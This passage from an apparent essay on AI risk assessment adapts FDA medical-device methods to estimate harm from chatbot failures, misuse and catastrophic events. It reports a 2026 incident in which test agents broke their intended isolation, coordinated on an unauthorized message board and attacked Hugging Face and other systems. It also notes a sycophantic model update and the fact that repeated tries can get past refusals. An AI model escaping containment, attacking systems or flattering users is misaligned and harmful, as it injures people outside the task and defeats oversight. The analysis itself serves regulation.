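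OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Such a trial should limit exposure, because 1% of 500 million is only 5 million people, but it protects the remaining users only if the developer measures the thing that goes wrong. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The users in the trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other tests also looked good. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

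Testing each change separately would not have been enough either. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

When many failures share a cause, the average failure rate can be hard to measure. Suppose that on one day in 100, a bad update raises the failure rate of the system with a billion daily uses from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The system would fail a million times that day, and the long-run average would be 19,900 failures a day. An auditor who sampled one week at random would have about a 93% chance of missing the bad day, and would then estimate the average at about half its true value.

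Failures with a shared cause also weaken safety checks. If a model and a separate monitor each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same request one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each one's mistakes have a shared cause, perhaps because the developer built both from the same underlying model, both will miss about one request in 930, which is more than ten times as many. Raman and colleagues include such "simultaneous failures" in their definition of intolerable risk.

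One clear advantage of central control is that a developer can withdraw a faulty model almost as quickly as it released it. OpenAI did not have to contact 500 million people and send each of them a replacement. This advantage applies only to models that run on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Harm to people who never used the system

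The FDA's exposure count mainly covers patients, but the guidance also allows the agency to consider risks to health professionals and caregivers. A patient may be exposed to a device without ever knowing it exists, such as a faulty sterilizer indicator that a surgeon relies on. These people are all still close to the device, and a hospital could identify most of them.

An AI agent with access to other computers can harm people who have no connection with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models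 and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew where the attack had come from, reports that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but as a precaution it advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service.

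Counting customers would have missed nearly all of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company used only internally, and the incident did not affect customer data or how OpenAI's products worked. The model had no public users, so an exposure estimate based on public users would have been zero. The user numbers in the EU AI Act would not have helped either.

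OpenAI's isolated test environment was supposed to limit who could be exposed, just as a clinical trial confines a device to its study sites. Once the agents were outside it, the number of people exposed depended on which systems the agents could break into, and nobody could have worked out that number from a list of participants.

For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to count incidents than users:

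**Expected number of non-users harmed = number of incidents × average number of non-users harmed per incident**

The average is hard to estimate because a few large incidents can dominate it. If 99 break-ins harm 100 people each and the hundredth harms a million, the average is about 10,100, though no single break-in harmed close to that number. Someone who had seen only the first 99 would estimate it at 100. The formula is still better than one that starts from the number of users, because it includes the people at risk.

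### A calculation for conversations about suicide

A chatbot's response to a user who may be suicidal is one of the few AI risks for which a developer has published figures for two parts of the calculation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Dataconomy (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Multiplying 800 million by 0.15% gives about 1.2 million people a week, and the Australian Psychological Society gives the same figure.

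These 1.2 million people are the exposed population, a subgroup at higher risk like the one in the radiation therapy example.

A malfunction here is a reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's rules for conversations about self-harm and suicide, which include directing people to crisis helplines. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind. An automated grader judged the latest version of GPT-5 compliant in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The calculation uses the remaining 9% as the probability of a malfunction.

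Nobody has published the third figure, the probability that a poor reply leads to harm that a good one would have avoided. The range in the table, 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, is a guess.

| Step | Multiply by | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | | 800,000,000 |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Users who get a poor reply | 9% | 108,000 |
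| Users harmed, high guess | 1 in 100 | 1,080 |
| Users harmed, middle guess | 1 in 1,000 | 108 |
| Users harmed, low guess | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 |

ChatGPT has gained users since then. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who is in charge of consumer products at OpenAI, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the other percentages were unchanged, 1.8 million people a week would now have these conversations and 162,000 would get a poor reply. The 162,000 should not be used as an estimate for today, because the 91% describes a model from October 2025.

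More recent models probably do better. In an evaluation published in August 2026, the research organization Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes did poorly in less obvious cases, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide.

#### Why 9% is probably too high

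OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, because a test that models always pass cannot show improvement. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In an addendum to GPT-5's system card (its published safety documentation), OpenAI says it built similar tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

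A mixture of easy and hard conversations would give a much lower rate. If one real conversation in ten were as hard as the test, and the model replied badly in 1% of the others, the overall rate would be 1.8%, and the number of people getting a poor reply would fall from 108,000 to 21,600. These proportions are invented, but OpenAI could replace them with real ones by grading a random sample of actual conversations.

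OpenAI seems to have done something close to this already. It estimates that its recent changes reduced the rate of non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. It does not give the rate before or after the changes, either of which would be more useful for this calculation than the 91%.

The rules also count a reply as non-compliant if it falls short on a single point, even if it would not hurt anyone. Clinicians who rated the models' replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the 9% may be replies that many experts would accept. Random variation matters much less, because with 1,000 test conversations it gives the 9% a margin of error of only about 1.8 percentage points.

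The estimate could also be too low. The 9% applies to a single test conversation, while a person in distress may have several in a week. With three equally difficult conversations and independent failures, the chance of at least one poor reply would be about 25%. Some users may also have been using the previous version of the model. At its failure rate of 23%, 276,000 people would get a poor reply. I still expect 9% to be too high for ordinary conversations, because every case in the test was selected for difficulty.

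#### Errors in the number of people exposed

The 1.2 million figure is less certain than a count of implants, because OpenAI has to detect these conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them.

Suppose 800,000 users a week actually show signs of suicidal planning, and the system detects 75% of them, or 600,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.075% of everyone else, that adds another 600,000 people. The total is 1.2 million, as before, but half of those people were wrongly flagged, and the system missed 200,000 who do show signs. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, and does not say how much it has corrected them for such errors.

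Multiplying the weekly figure by 52, which gives 62 million, also doesn't give the yearly number of people, because someone who is suicidal for two months may be counted eight or nine times. The yearly number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people returned every week, to 62 million, if nobody returned.

#### What the calculation is good for

The calculation cannot establish how many people ChatGPT harms, because its answer spans a thousandfold range. Correcting the number of people exposed might change the result by a factor of two, and correcting the failure rate might change it by a factor of five or ten. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how likely a poor reply is to lead to harm, so research on that question would narrow the range most.

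The calculation is also better at comparing two versions of a model than at judging either one. Raising compliance from 77% to 91% cuts the number of poor replies by 61%, from 276,000 to 108,000. If a poor reply is equally dangerous from either version, the expected number of people harmed also falls by 61%, whatever the true probability of harm. OpenAI estimated that poor replies fell by 65% in real use, which is close to this and suggests that the difficult test was a reasonable guide to relative improvement even though it overstated the absolute failure rate.

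Growth in users can cancel out an improvement in the failure rate. If weekly users rise from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the failure rate has to fall from 9% to 6% just to keep the number of poor replies at 108,000. A developer that reported only its failure rate could show steady progress while the number of people harmed stayed the same or rose.

A regulator could also run the calculation backwards. If 108,000 people a week were getting poor replies and the regulator wanted fewer than 10 of them to be harmed, each person's probability of harm would have to be below 1 in 10,800. Clinicians may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the probability directly.

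Finally, the calculation leaves out the people the chatbot helps. On the same figures, about 1,092,000 people a week get a compliant reply, roughly ten for every person who gets a poor one. If the harm prevented and the harm caused were equally serious, ChatGPT would do more harm than good in these conversations only if a poor reply were more than about ten times as likely to hurt someone as a compliant reply was to protect them. Nobody has measured either probability. A favourable balance would not excuse a fault that OpenAI could fix, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to stop the chatbot from answering such users at all.

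## Severity, misuse and catastrophic harm

The chatbot calculation counted the people harmed but did not weight the harm by severity, so a user left slightly more discouraged by a poor reply counted the same as one who died. The FDA avoids this by assessing severity separately from likelihood, and its 2016 guidance sorts harm into three levels.

| Severity level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths, and injuries that threaten life, cause permanent damage or need treatment to prevent it |
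| Non-serious adverse events | Minor, temporary or medically reversible injuries |
| Events without reported harm | Malfunctions, nonconformities and complications that hurt nobody, including violations at a factory that released no defective devices |

Duration counts too. The FDA's worksheet asks how long a harmful event lasts, whether it is reversible and what treatment it requires.

Combining severity and likelihood into one score would require deciding how different harms compare, such as how many cases of minor bleeding equal one death, and the FDA doesn't set such a standard. In the implant example, it judged the severity of the added risk to be low and then judged the likelihood separately. If two faults were each expected to harm 10 patients in 100,000, one by bruising them and the other by killing them, a count of patients harmed would rank the faults as equal.

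The top severity level includes both a patient who needs an operation to prevent lasting damage and a patient who dies. The FDA has no higher level for an event that kills many people at once, and it considers the number of victims only when assessing the likelihood of risk. This suits most devices, which harm patients one at a time. For AI, Raman and colleagues recommend a graded scale that might start with 0 to 10 deaths, continue with 11 to 100, and go up to 10 million.

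### What an average hides

Two imaginary AI products could both have an expected death toll of 10 a year. The first has a flaw that gives each of its million users a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it in a given year. The second has no such flaw, but it creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people.

| | Flaw that kills users | Catastrophic event |
|---|---|---|
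| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | 99.995% | 0.0001% |
| Typical year | About 10 deaths | No deaths |
| Standard deviation | About 3 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

A regulator who cares only about the number of lives lost could treat the two risks alike. Spending more to remove the second risk than the first would, on average, save fewer lives per dollar.

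There are still good reasons to treat them differently. The flaw produces evidence every year, so investigators can find it and the developer can fix it after a few deaths, whereas the catastrophe would come without such warning. The catastrophe's probability is also much harder to check, and if it were really 1 in 10,000, the expected death toll would be 1,000 a year. Most of the victims would probably never have used the product or gained anything from it. Finally, 10 million deaths in one event could overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause many further deaths, although a complete estimate of the toll would already include these.

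Many regulators handle the difference by setting two kinds of limit, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. An individual limit restricts any one person's chance of dying, and many regulators set it at one in a million per year. A societal limit restricts the chance that a single event kills a group of people.

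The two imaginary products fail different tests. The flaw exceeds the common individual limit tenfold. The catastrophe passes it easily, because 10 expected deaths spread over the world's population give each person a risk of about 1 in 800 million. It would fail almost any societal limit. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, uses this one:

**Maximum probability per year = 0.00001 ÷ N², for an accident that kills 10 × N people**

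An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the permitted *expected* deaths fall tenfold. Koessler and colleagues call the decline in probability exponential, but it is quadratic. The formula would allow a probability of 1 in 100 million billion a year for an accident that kills 10 million people, though it was written for far smaller accidents.

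Regulators disagree widely about how averse to large accidents they should be. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

### Extending the method to severe AI risks

Applying such limits to AI depends on four premises:

1. Analysts can list the main ways in which a model might cause severe harm.
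2. They can estimate the probability of each.
3. They can count the harms on one scale.
4. Someone with the authority to do so can set a limit.

If all four hold, a regulator can add up a model's risks and compare the total with the limit. The FDA's method requires much less, because the agency usually starts from one known fault and sets no numerical limit.

The first premise is hard to satisfy for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. Koessler and colleagues think a complete set of pathways to harm would be extremely difficult to produce, and they suggest that developers begin with a few key scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for wider coverage. Under its method, assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the parts of society it could affect,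 and look for hazards connected with each.

They do this partly because the usual engineering tools don't work well for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. The model may also fail in a way that its designers left out of their analysis.

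Many severe harms would not involve a malfunction. A model that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help a terrorist design a toxin, and in both cases it would be doing what its user asked. The FDA's malfunction factor would then be close to zero even if the model was very dangerous. Assessing misuse requires other factors, such as how many people attempt an attack, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

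Terrorists and criminals caused harm before AI, so analysts have to isolate the harm that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether to measure the increase against a world without AI or one with the models that competitors have already released.

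Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each model with existing ones could let the total risk grow rapidly. If each of 20 successive models raised a risk by 5% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the risk would end up at more than two and a half times its original level.

### A ransomware model in numbers

The most detailed attempt to satisfy the second premise concerns cybercrime, where analysts have at least some records of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organization SaferAI, models nine different attacks. In one, small criminal groups break into businesses with roughly 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

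The researchers first chose the scenarios, built a model of each, and estimated the risk if criminals had no useful help from AI. They then picked benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to represent an AI model's capability. Experts estimated how each factor would change as AI became able to solve harder tasks, and a computer simulation combined the estimates.

The estimates without AI were as follows.

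| Factor | Best estimate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 (range 1 to 40) | About 700 criminal affiliates, narrowed by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | The probabilities of the separate stages, multiplied together |
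| Cost of a successful attack | About $0.8 million | $650,000 for recovery, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom |

Only about 30% of victims pay a ransom, so the $165,000 is 30% of an average payment of $550,000. Multiplying the four factors gives the expected loss:

**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year**

The researchers published their working, so readers can check it, and the number of attempts does not fit well with the success rate. The estimate of 350 attempts came from records suggesting about 35 successful attacks per group per year, assuming that one attempt in ten succeeds. At the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same records would imply about 550 attempts. The researchers chose 200, which would produce only about 13 successes per group at that rate. They explain that they gave more weight to how many attacks a group of ten people could manage.

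#### Adding AI to the estimate

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model play five experts. The simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

With the AI models of 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely loss of about $103 million a year, and 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

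The $103 million and the $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes almost no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of much larger losses. When the researchers compared averages, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

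The simulation also avoids an error from the implant example, where multiplying pessimistic figures exaggerated the risk. Multiplying the 95th percentile of every factor here would give a loss of more than $10 billion, several times the simulation's 95th percentile.

In the chatbot calculation, most of the uncertainty came from one unknown probability. Here all four factors contribute about equally, so no single study would narrow the range much. The result also depends on the choice of experts. The human experts expected AI to increase the risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. One human expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure.

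Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "high". That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, and the mismatch over the number of attempts is an example of what people can find by examining the numbers.

#### Attackers who adapt

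Criminals, unlike faulty implants, look for the weakest targets and change their methods when defences improve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI report, names rapid change and scarce data as major problems for modelling cyber risk. Attackers rarely publicize their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Success rates from past attacks also reflect the defences in place at the time, which may since have improved.

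Adaptation also affects the safeguards on AI models. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who share a working method will do better still, because their later attempts are no longer independent. The average refusal rate in a test is therefore a poor guide to what a determined person could obtain.

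Estimates of misuse can still be useful, but these problems limit how long an estimate stays accurate. Murray and colleagues expect analysts to have to keep updating their models and eventually replace them. A regulator could reasonably give any estimate of misuse an expiry date.

### Events that have never happened

Ransomware attacks happen every day, but an AI-assisted attack that kills millions of people has never happened. Its absence so far provides very little reassurance. By the calculation used earlier for the implant, four years of widespread chatbot use without such an attack give a 95% upper bound of about 53% on its annual probability. Showing from experience alone that the annual probability was below one in a million would take about 3 million years without an attack, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

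Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem and developed probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident into more common events whose rates they can measure. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the technique to AI. Where there is little or no history, they ask assessors to estimate the probability within a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and to record their evidence and assumptions. The results go into a report card that combines all the assessed risks.

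Broad probability ranges avoid the false precision of a figure such as 0.37%, but they widen quickly when analysts combine them. If a catastrophe requires three steps in turn, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, its overall probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If it would kill 10 million people, the expected death toll is between 10 and 10,000.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such probabilities as a basis for policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with the frequency of past events, as insurers do for car accidents, with theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, or with personal judgement. Forecasts of human extinction caused by AI rest on personal judgement alone, they argue, because there are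 no comparable past cases and no established theory.

A good record on ordinary questions does not solve this, because rare events provide little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none happens, the forecaster may have been right, since that outcome has a probability of 37%. The same record would also be consistent with a true chance of 0.01% each. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

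Their argument is strongest for extinction and other unprecedented events. It applies less to the ransomware model, which uses criminal records, surveys of victims and data on payments, though estimating the effect of future AI still requires judgement. Koessler and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, and they oppose using a number alone to decide whether a company may release a model.

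The remaining disagreement is whether a rough probability does more good than harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. Writing down an estimate lets others challenge its assumptions. However, officials may remember the number and forget how uncertain it was. A band that spans a factor of 1,000 is less likely to mislead them than a single figure.

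### Counting different harms on one scale

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars. This is a sensible simplification for extortion, but they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and can kill people by disabling critical infrastructure. Including deaths in a dollar total would require assigning a dollar value to each life.

According to Koessler and colleagues, shipping regulators have estimated how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death. They based the estimate on aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and used airlines' revenue to measure the benefits. The same approach would undervalue AI if its main benefits were scientific discoveries that never appeared in a developer's revenue.

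Social harms are harder still to count. If a recruitment model lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 9% for a group of 100,000 applicants, the group loses about 1,000 interviews. A statistician could detect that loss, but nobody could name the 1,000 people who would otherwise have had an interview. The figure also leaves out any loss of trust among the other applicants. A flood of false news stories before an election may have no identifiable victims, even if it damages the election for everyone.

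Raman and colleagues include discrimination, lost trust and weakened democratic norms among the harms a developer should assess. They warn that relying on probabilistic risk assessment alone could focus attention on the dangers analysts can quantify. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, while researchers develop measures for the rest.

The FDA's practice suggests how to avoid relying on the third premise. The agency keeps deaths, minor injuries and harmless malfunctions in separate categories and weighs them by judgement. An AI regulator could set one limit for deaths and another for financial losses, and require a written assessment of effects on elections or discrimination. It would have no single total to compare with a limit, and would have to explain how it judged a model that did well on one measure and badly on another.

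A regulator that sets separate limits also has to make sure that the total risk they allow is acceptable. US regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If an AI regulator limited only the individual scenarios, a model could meet all nine cybercrime limits and still add an unacceptable amount of risk overall.

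### Who sets the limit

The fourth premise is about values more than measurement. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators usually base a limit on risks people already accept, such as those of driving, or copy one from another industry. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

Many industries set two limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

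European medical device law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which the European Commission interpreted as excluding economic considerations. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the bodies that certify devices were unsure when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants advised their clients to put any cost analysis in a separate document, so these companies still made trade-offs, but regulators and patients could no longer see them.

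The paper uses this history to criticize the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which borrowed the same phrase. It favours a standard of reasonableness, with costs and benefits stated openly and input from the people affected.

A limit on risk also needs a unit. US aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year. For AI, a limit per model would let the total risk grow with the number of models. If 20 releases each added 0.01 percentage points to the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon, together they would add 0.2 points. A limit per year might not cover an attack that took three years to prepare.

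Companies have an incentive to choose a lenient limit, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators should ideally set the limit. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds.

### Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, to help set the capability thresholds that developers already use. Once an acceptable level of risk is defined, analysts model how harm could occur and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. The developer then tests for those capabilities, which is much easier than estimating the risk again for every model.

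The ransomware model illustrates the steps. Suppose a regulator will accept no more than $20 million a year in extra losses from this type of attack. If each successful attack causes $0.8 million in losses, that allows 25 more than the 128 expected without AI, or 153 in total. If the groups still make 2,000 attempts a year, the success rate can rise from 6.4% to at most 7.65%.

Experts would then judge which benchmark tasks an AI model could solve without raising criminals' success rate above 7.65%. The ability to solve anything harder would become the capability threshold. If AI also led criminals to make 10% more attempts, the permitted success rate would fall to about 7%, and the threshold would have to be stricter.

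The result is only as reliable as the link between the benchmark and the crime. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so they used a benchmark of hacking puzzles instead, and they note that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with performance on it. A developer could therefore measure its model's score on those puzzles precisely and still learn almost nothing about the size of ransoms.

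Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold, rather than choosing it directly, makes the accepted level of harm explicit and lets a regulator apply the same level to different dangers. A company that chooses capability thresholds directly might be much stricter about hacking than about biological weapons without noticing.

It also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final number. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

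#### Safety margins

Raman and colleagues would set thresholds well below the point where harm becomes intolerable. They define a "substantial" increase in risk as one that is more than detectable, and recommend acting at about that level, before the risk becomes severe. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold such as halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. They do not want every detectable increase to count as intolerable, since that would discourage developers from running sensitive tests.

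Their advice to compare the upper end of a confidence interval with the threshold works well for an experiment, where a larger sample narrows the interval. But the range in the ransomware model mostly reflects what the experts do not know. Asking 500 experts instead of nine would describe that uncertainty more accurately but might not reduce it.

With a limit of $500 million a year, for example, the ransomware scenario would pass if judged by its most likely value of $103 million but fail if judged by its upper value of $1.75 billion. A rule based on upper values would block almost any model whose risks experts found hard to estimate, including some harmless ones, but a rule based on most likely values would ignore the large losses that are the main reason for concern.

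Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. A regulator following that principle might use the upper value for biological weapons and a value closer to the average for financial fraud, where victims can receive compensation and developers can correct their mistakes.

### What developers use

The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 allow them to define thresholds by estimated risk, capability or other factors. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks based on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that these companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was, though at least one planned to take likelihood into account.

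Murray and colleagues described typical practice similarly in December 2025. If a test finds that a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, the developer applies a specified set of safeguards. They object that this approach does not measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Developers have been more willing to put numbers on severity than on likelihood. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework covers risks that OpenAI considers plausible but sets no maximum probability for them. In a 2025 report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models might sabotage people's work as very low but not negligible, without giving a percentage.

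The FDA also described the implant's likelihood of risk only as "low", but it published the counts behind that word, so a reader who disagrees can calculate the rate. A developer has no such counts for a catastrophe that has never happened, but it can still publish its test results, its assumptions about who might misuse the model, and the range of probabilities its own experts consider credible.

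## Judging risk before release, for devices and for AI

A device that is not yet on sale has no complaint files or incident reports, so the FDA's reviewers rely on laboratory tests, the record of similar products and sometimes a clinical trial. AI developers are in much the same position before they release a model, so the FDA's premarket methods suit their problem better than the three factors do.

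### What the FDA weighs before sale

For 510(k) notifications, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) lists five considerations about risk. The 2019 guidance for PMA applications and De Novo requests covers the same five.

Reviewers start with the severity, types, number and rates of harmful events. These include complications of the procedure, such as a bad reaction to the anaesthetic during an implant operation. Reviewers also consider how likely a harmful event is, whether anyone can predict which patients will suffer one, and how long the harm lasts. For diagnostic devices, they add the risk from false results, since a false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment and a false negative can leave a disease untreated. They then consider the harms together, because several minor ones can combine to affect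 a patient seriously.

| Question | Before sale | In enforcement (2016 guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the device fail? | Part of the evidence about harm | A factor of its own |
| How likely is harm? | Share of the intended population expected to suffer a harmful event | Share of patients with a nonconforming device who suffer harm |
| How many people are exposed? | Not a factor | A factor of its own |
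| How bad is the harm, and how long does it last? | Severity and duration | Severity, which the FDA assesses separately from likelihood |
| What if a diagnostic result is wrong? | A factor of its own | Counts as indirect harm |

Leaving out the number of patients makes sense when deciding whether a device is worth having, because its benefits and harms both grow with use. The number matters more when the estimate of harm is wrong.

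Suppose the FDA expects a device to prevent 20 strokes and cause 2 equally serious bleeds in every 1,000 patients. If the device really causes 30 bleeds per 1,000, it leaves a net 10 people worse off in every 1,000. The FDA would much rather discover that after 1,000 patients than after a million, when a net 10,000 people would be worse off. A large exposed population is therefore a reason to want better evidence before release, even though population size is not on the premarket list.

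### A pump that is more likely to malfunction

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA will generally find a new device equivalent to its predicate if it is at least as beneficial and no riskier. If it is less beneficial and riskier, the FDA generally will not. Reviewers need a full benefit-risk assessment mainly when benefit and risk have both risen or both fallen.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an infusion pump for ambulances and helicopters. Its predicate is a pump that delivers fluids and drugs to patients in hospital. The new pump is smaller, has a simpler interface and runs entirely on a battery. Vibration, impacts and extreme temperatures could damage it, and a damaged pump might deliver too much or too little of a drug, or deliver it late.

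The manufacturer tests the pump under simulated worst-case conditions, including humidity, changes in air pressure, leaking fluid and blocked tubes. The tests show that its calibration can drift, but only after repeated exposure to transport conditions. The manufacturer therefore changes the label to require preventive maintenance after every 100 hours of mobile use, which is more often than the hospital pump needs it.

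The FDA concludes that it would probably clear the pump because the benefits outweigh the added risk of drift. Patients could receive intravenous drugs on the way to hospital, and crews could treat large numbers of people after a chemical or nuclear emergency.

The example centers on the first of the three factors, a higher likelihood of malfunction. However, the FDA gives no rate for the drift, no probability that a drifting pump harms a patient, and no estimate of how many patients would be exposed. It mentions large numbers of patients only as a benefit. The decision depends on knowing when the pump fails, so that the manufacturer can set a maintenance interval that should prevent most failures. It also depends on ambulance crews following the label, and bench tests cannot show whether they will.

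Lower risk alone is not enough for the FDA to accept a device. In another example, a laser for toenail fungus uses much less power than its predicate and is safer, but it works for fewer patients, and the manufacturer's photographs and data are inconsistent. The FDA would probably reject it.

An AI developer could use this comparative method by testing each model against the previous one. But as Raman and colleagues found, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The FDA's requirement that extra risk come with extra or equivalent benefit does not prevent this, since a developer could probably point to some new benefit in every release.

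### Accepting uncertainty in exchange for later data

The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains when the agency may allow a device onto the market with less evidence than it would like. The main candidates are breakthrough devices, which address life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and devices for small groups of patients, where a large trial may be impossible. Congress went further and let the FDA waive proof of effectiveness for some devices for rare conditions.

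Congress also requires the FDA to consider whether data collected after approval could reduce what a manufacturer must prove beforehand. Under PMA, the evidence must still meet the legal standard of reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, but the estimates behind that conclusion can be less precise.

Accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for later data works only if those data arrive. The FDA can order studies after approval for devices that go through PMA. Its powers over 510(k) devices are narrower, and it acknowledges that it must consider those limits before accepting more uncertainty. A regulator that could not require later studies would give up evidence before release and might never get the later data.

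The FDA may also be less willing to make the exchange than its guidance implies. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary on a blog for device lawyers, that the device center has in practice been reluctant to let postmarket data make up for gaps in premarket data.

### Asking patients how much risk they would accept

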